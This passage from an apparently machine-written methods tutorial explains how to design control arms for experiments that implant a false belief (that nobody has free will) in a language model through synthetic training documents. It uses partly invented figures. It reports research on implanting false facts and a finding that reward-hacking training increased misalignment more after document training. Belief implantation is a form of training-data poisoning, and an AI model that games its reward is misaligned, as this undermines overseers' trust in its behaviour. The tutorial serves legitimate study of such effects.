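The cake model's 3-point drift from the untouched model is not clearly different from zero, with an interval of about −3 ± 3.7. This doesn't show that there was no drift, so it would be wrong to go back to the raw shift of −12. The experimenter should decide to use the irrelevant arm before seeing the results and keep to that decision.

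### Whether drift and belief effects add up

The −9 is the effect of the belief only if the free-will model drifted by the same 3 points as the cake model and the belief's effect was added to that drift. This might not be true for several reasons.

A percentage score has limits at 0 and 100, so equal changes in points can reflect very different changes in the model. One way to check whether this affects the results is to convert each score p to log-odds, ln(p/(100 − p)), which stretches the scale near its ends. A fall from 95 to 90 is a change of −0.75 in log-odds, while a fall from 62 to 59 is only −0.13. In the worked example, all the scores are far from the limits, so the choice of scale hardly matters. The corrected shift is 75% of the raw shift in points and 74% in log-odds. If the untouched model had chosen the stricter option 95% of the time, the two scales could give different answers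 about whether the effects are additive.

Starting scores can also affect how far answers move. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, the model's probabilities for statements related to the implanted claim rose most for those it had rated improbable before training and fell most for those it had rated probable. The average rank correlation between starting probability and change was −0.67 for statements that the claim should have made more likely. Unrelated statements showed no such trend. The punishment dilemmas in the example start at 62 and the unrelated ones at 40, so part of any difference in how far their scores move could come from their starting points. The experimenter could avoid this by pairing each punishment dilemma with an unrelated one that has a similar starting score.

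A direct test requires two more arms, each with twice as much training. One model reads the cake documents and an equal number about Roman concrete, and the other reads the cake and free-will documents. This is a two-by-two design in which one factor is extra irrelevant training. If the models score 57 and 48, the difference is again −9, and the additional drift has not changed the effect of the belief. If they score 57 and 38, the difference is −19, which suggests that drift makes the model more sensitive to the belief.

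With five runs in each of the four arms, the interval for the change between the two differences is about ±5.7, so this test could detect a change from −9 to −19 but would probably miss one from −9 to −12. In *Shallow Beliefs*, reward-hacking training increased misalignment about four times as much after document training, so large departures from simple addition do occur.

### Separating a belief from a persona

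The opposite implant can separate effects that depend on what the documents claim from effects that come from their subject or style. Suppose a model trained to believe that everyone has full free will scores 63 on the punishment dilemmas. The experimenter can then split the corrected shift of −9 in two:

Effect of the claim's direction = [P(target) − P(opposite)]/2 = (50 − 63)/2 = −6.5

Shared effect = [P(target) + P(opposite)]/2 − P(irrelevant) = 56.5 − 59 = −2.5

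If both sets of documents encourage the model to adopt the persona of a thoughtful expert on brains and law, and that persona is lenient, its influence appears in the shared effect. If the opposite arm had scored 51, the shared effect would have been −8.5, and the claim itself would explain almost none of the change in scores.

This calculation assumes that the two beliefs have equal effects in opposite directions. That may be false if the model already believes people have free will, because documents saying so would then teach it little. The calculation also can't separate the effect of a belief from the effect of a persona that goes with it. One set of documents might make the model answer like a prison reformer and the other like a stern judge, and the difference in verdicts would look like the effect of the claim.

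Graded doses can help here if persona and belief change at different rates. The experimenter trains several models on different numbers of free-will documents and fills the rest of each training set with cake documents. *Shallow Beliefs* similarly kept the total number of documents roughly constant when testing different mixtures. In these invented results, the persona score comes from a questionnaire measuring how closely the model's answers resemble a prison reformer's.

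| Free-will documents | Cake documents | Belief that nobody has free will | Persona score | Punishment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 500 | 39,500 | 6% | 31 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 38,000 | 15% | 38 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 70% | 40 | 52 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 85% | 41 | 50 |

Most of the persona change has happened by 2,000 documents, when the punishment score has barely moved. The score then falls as the belief takes hold, which is evidence that the belief causes the fall. This evidence is indirect, because a persona might affect verdicts only once it passes some threshold. If the score had already fallen to 52 at 2,000 documents, the persona would have been the better explanation. If belief and persona had risen together, comparing doses would not have shown which one lowered the score.

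Another approach is to attach the belief to a named character. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training a model on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a claim even though the claim is false. The model then acted as if it believed the claim when its system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. The effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user.

In the free-will experiment, one arm could use documents saying that Qwen3 denies free will although people have it. If this model recommended shorter sentences only when addressed as Qwen3, learning about a character would be enough to produce leniency. The experimenter could also give the ordinary target model the dilemmas under another assistant's name. If the leniency persisted, it would be harder to attribute to the Qwen3 character, but its disappearance would be ambiguous, because the model might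 still hold the belief and answer as it expects the other assistant to.

### Similar comparisons with people

Studies of people use some of the same controls. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (Oktar, Lerner and colleagues, 2023) compared 137 students taking a moral philosophy course with 62 who were not. Over a semester, the philosophy students' views moved 0.26 points further on a seven-point scale. The control group was essential because the study measured the size of changes regardless of direction, so even random wavering would count as change. Views on seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates, which the course had no time to cover, did not change, much like the unrelated dilemmas in the worked example. However, the students chose their own courses, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. Genschow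 and colleagues reviewed 145 experiments that did manipulate belief. Texts and other materials against free will lowered belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations. The apparent effect was 0.42 when the comparison group saw material in favour of free will and 0.18 when it saw neutral material, which shows how much an opposite control can enlarge a contrast. The materials also weakened belief in dualism, the view that mind and body are separate, so they did not change one belief alone. Across nine experiments, punishment fell by 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.07, which is too wide to show clearly whether there is an effect.
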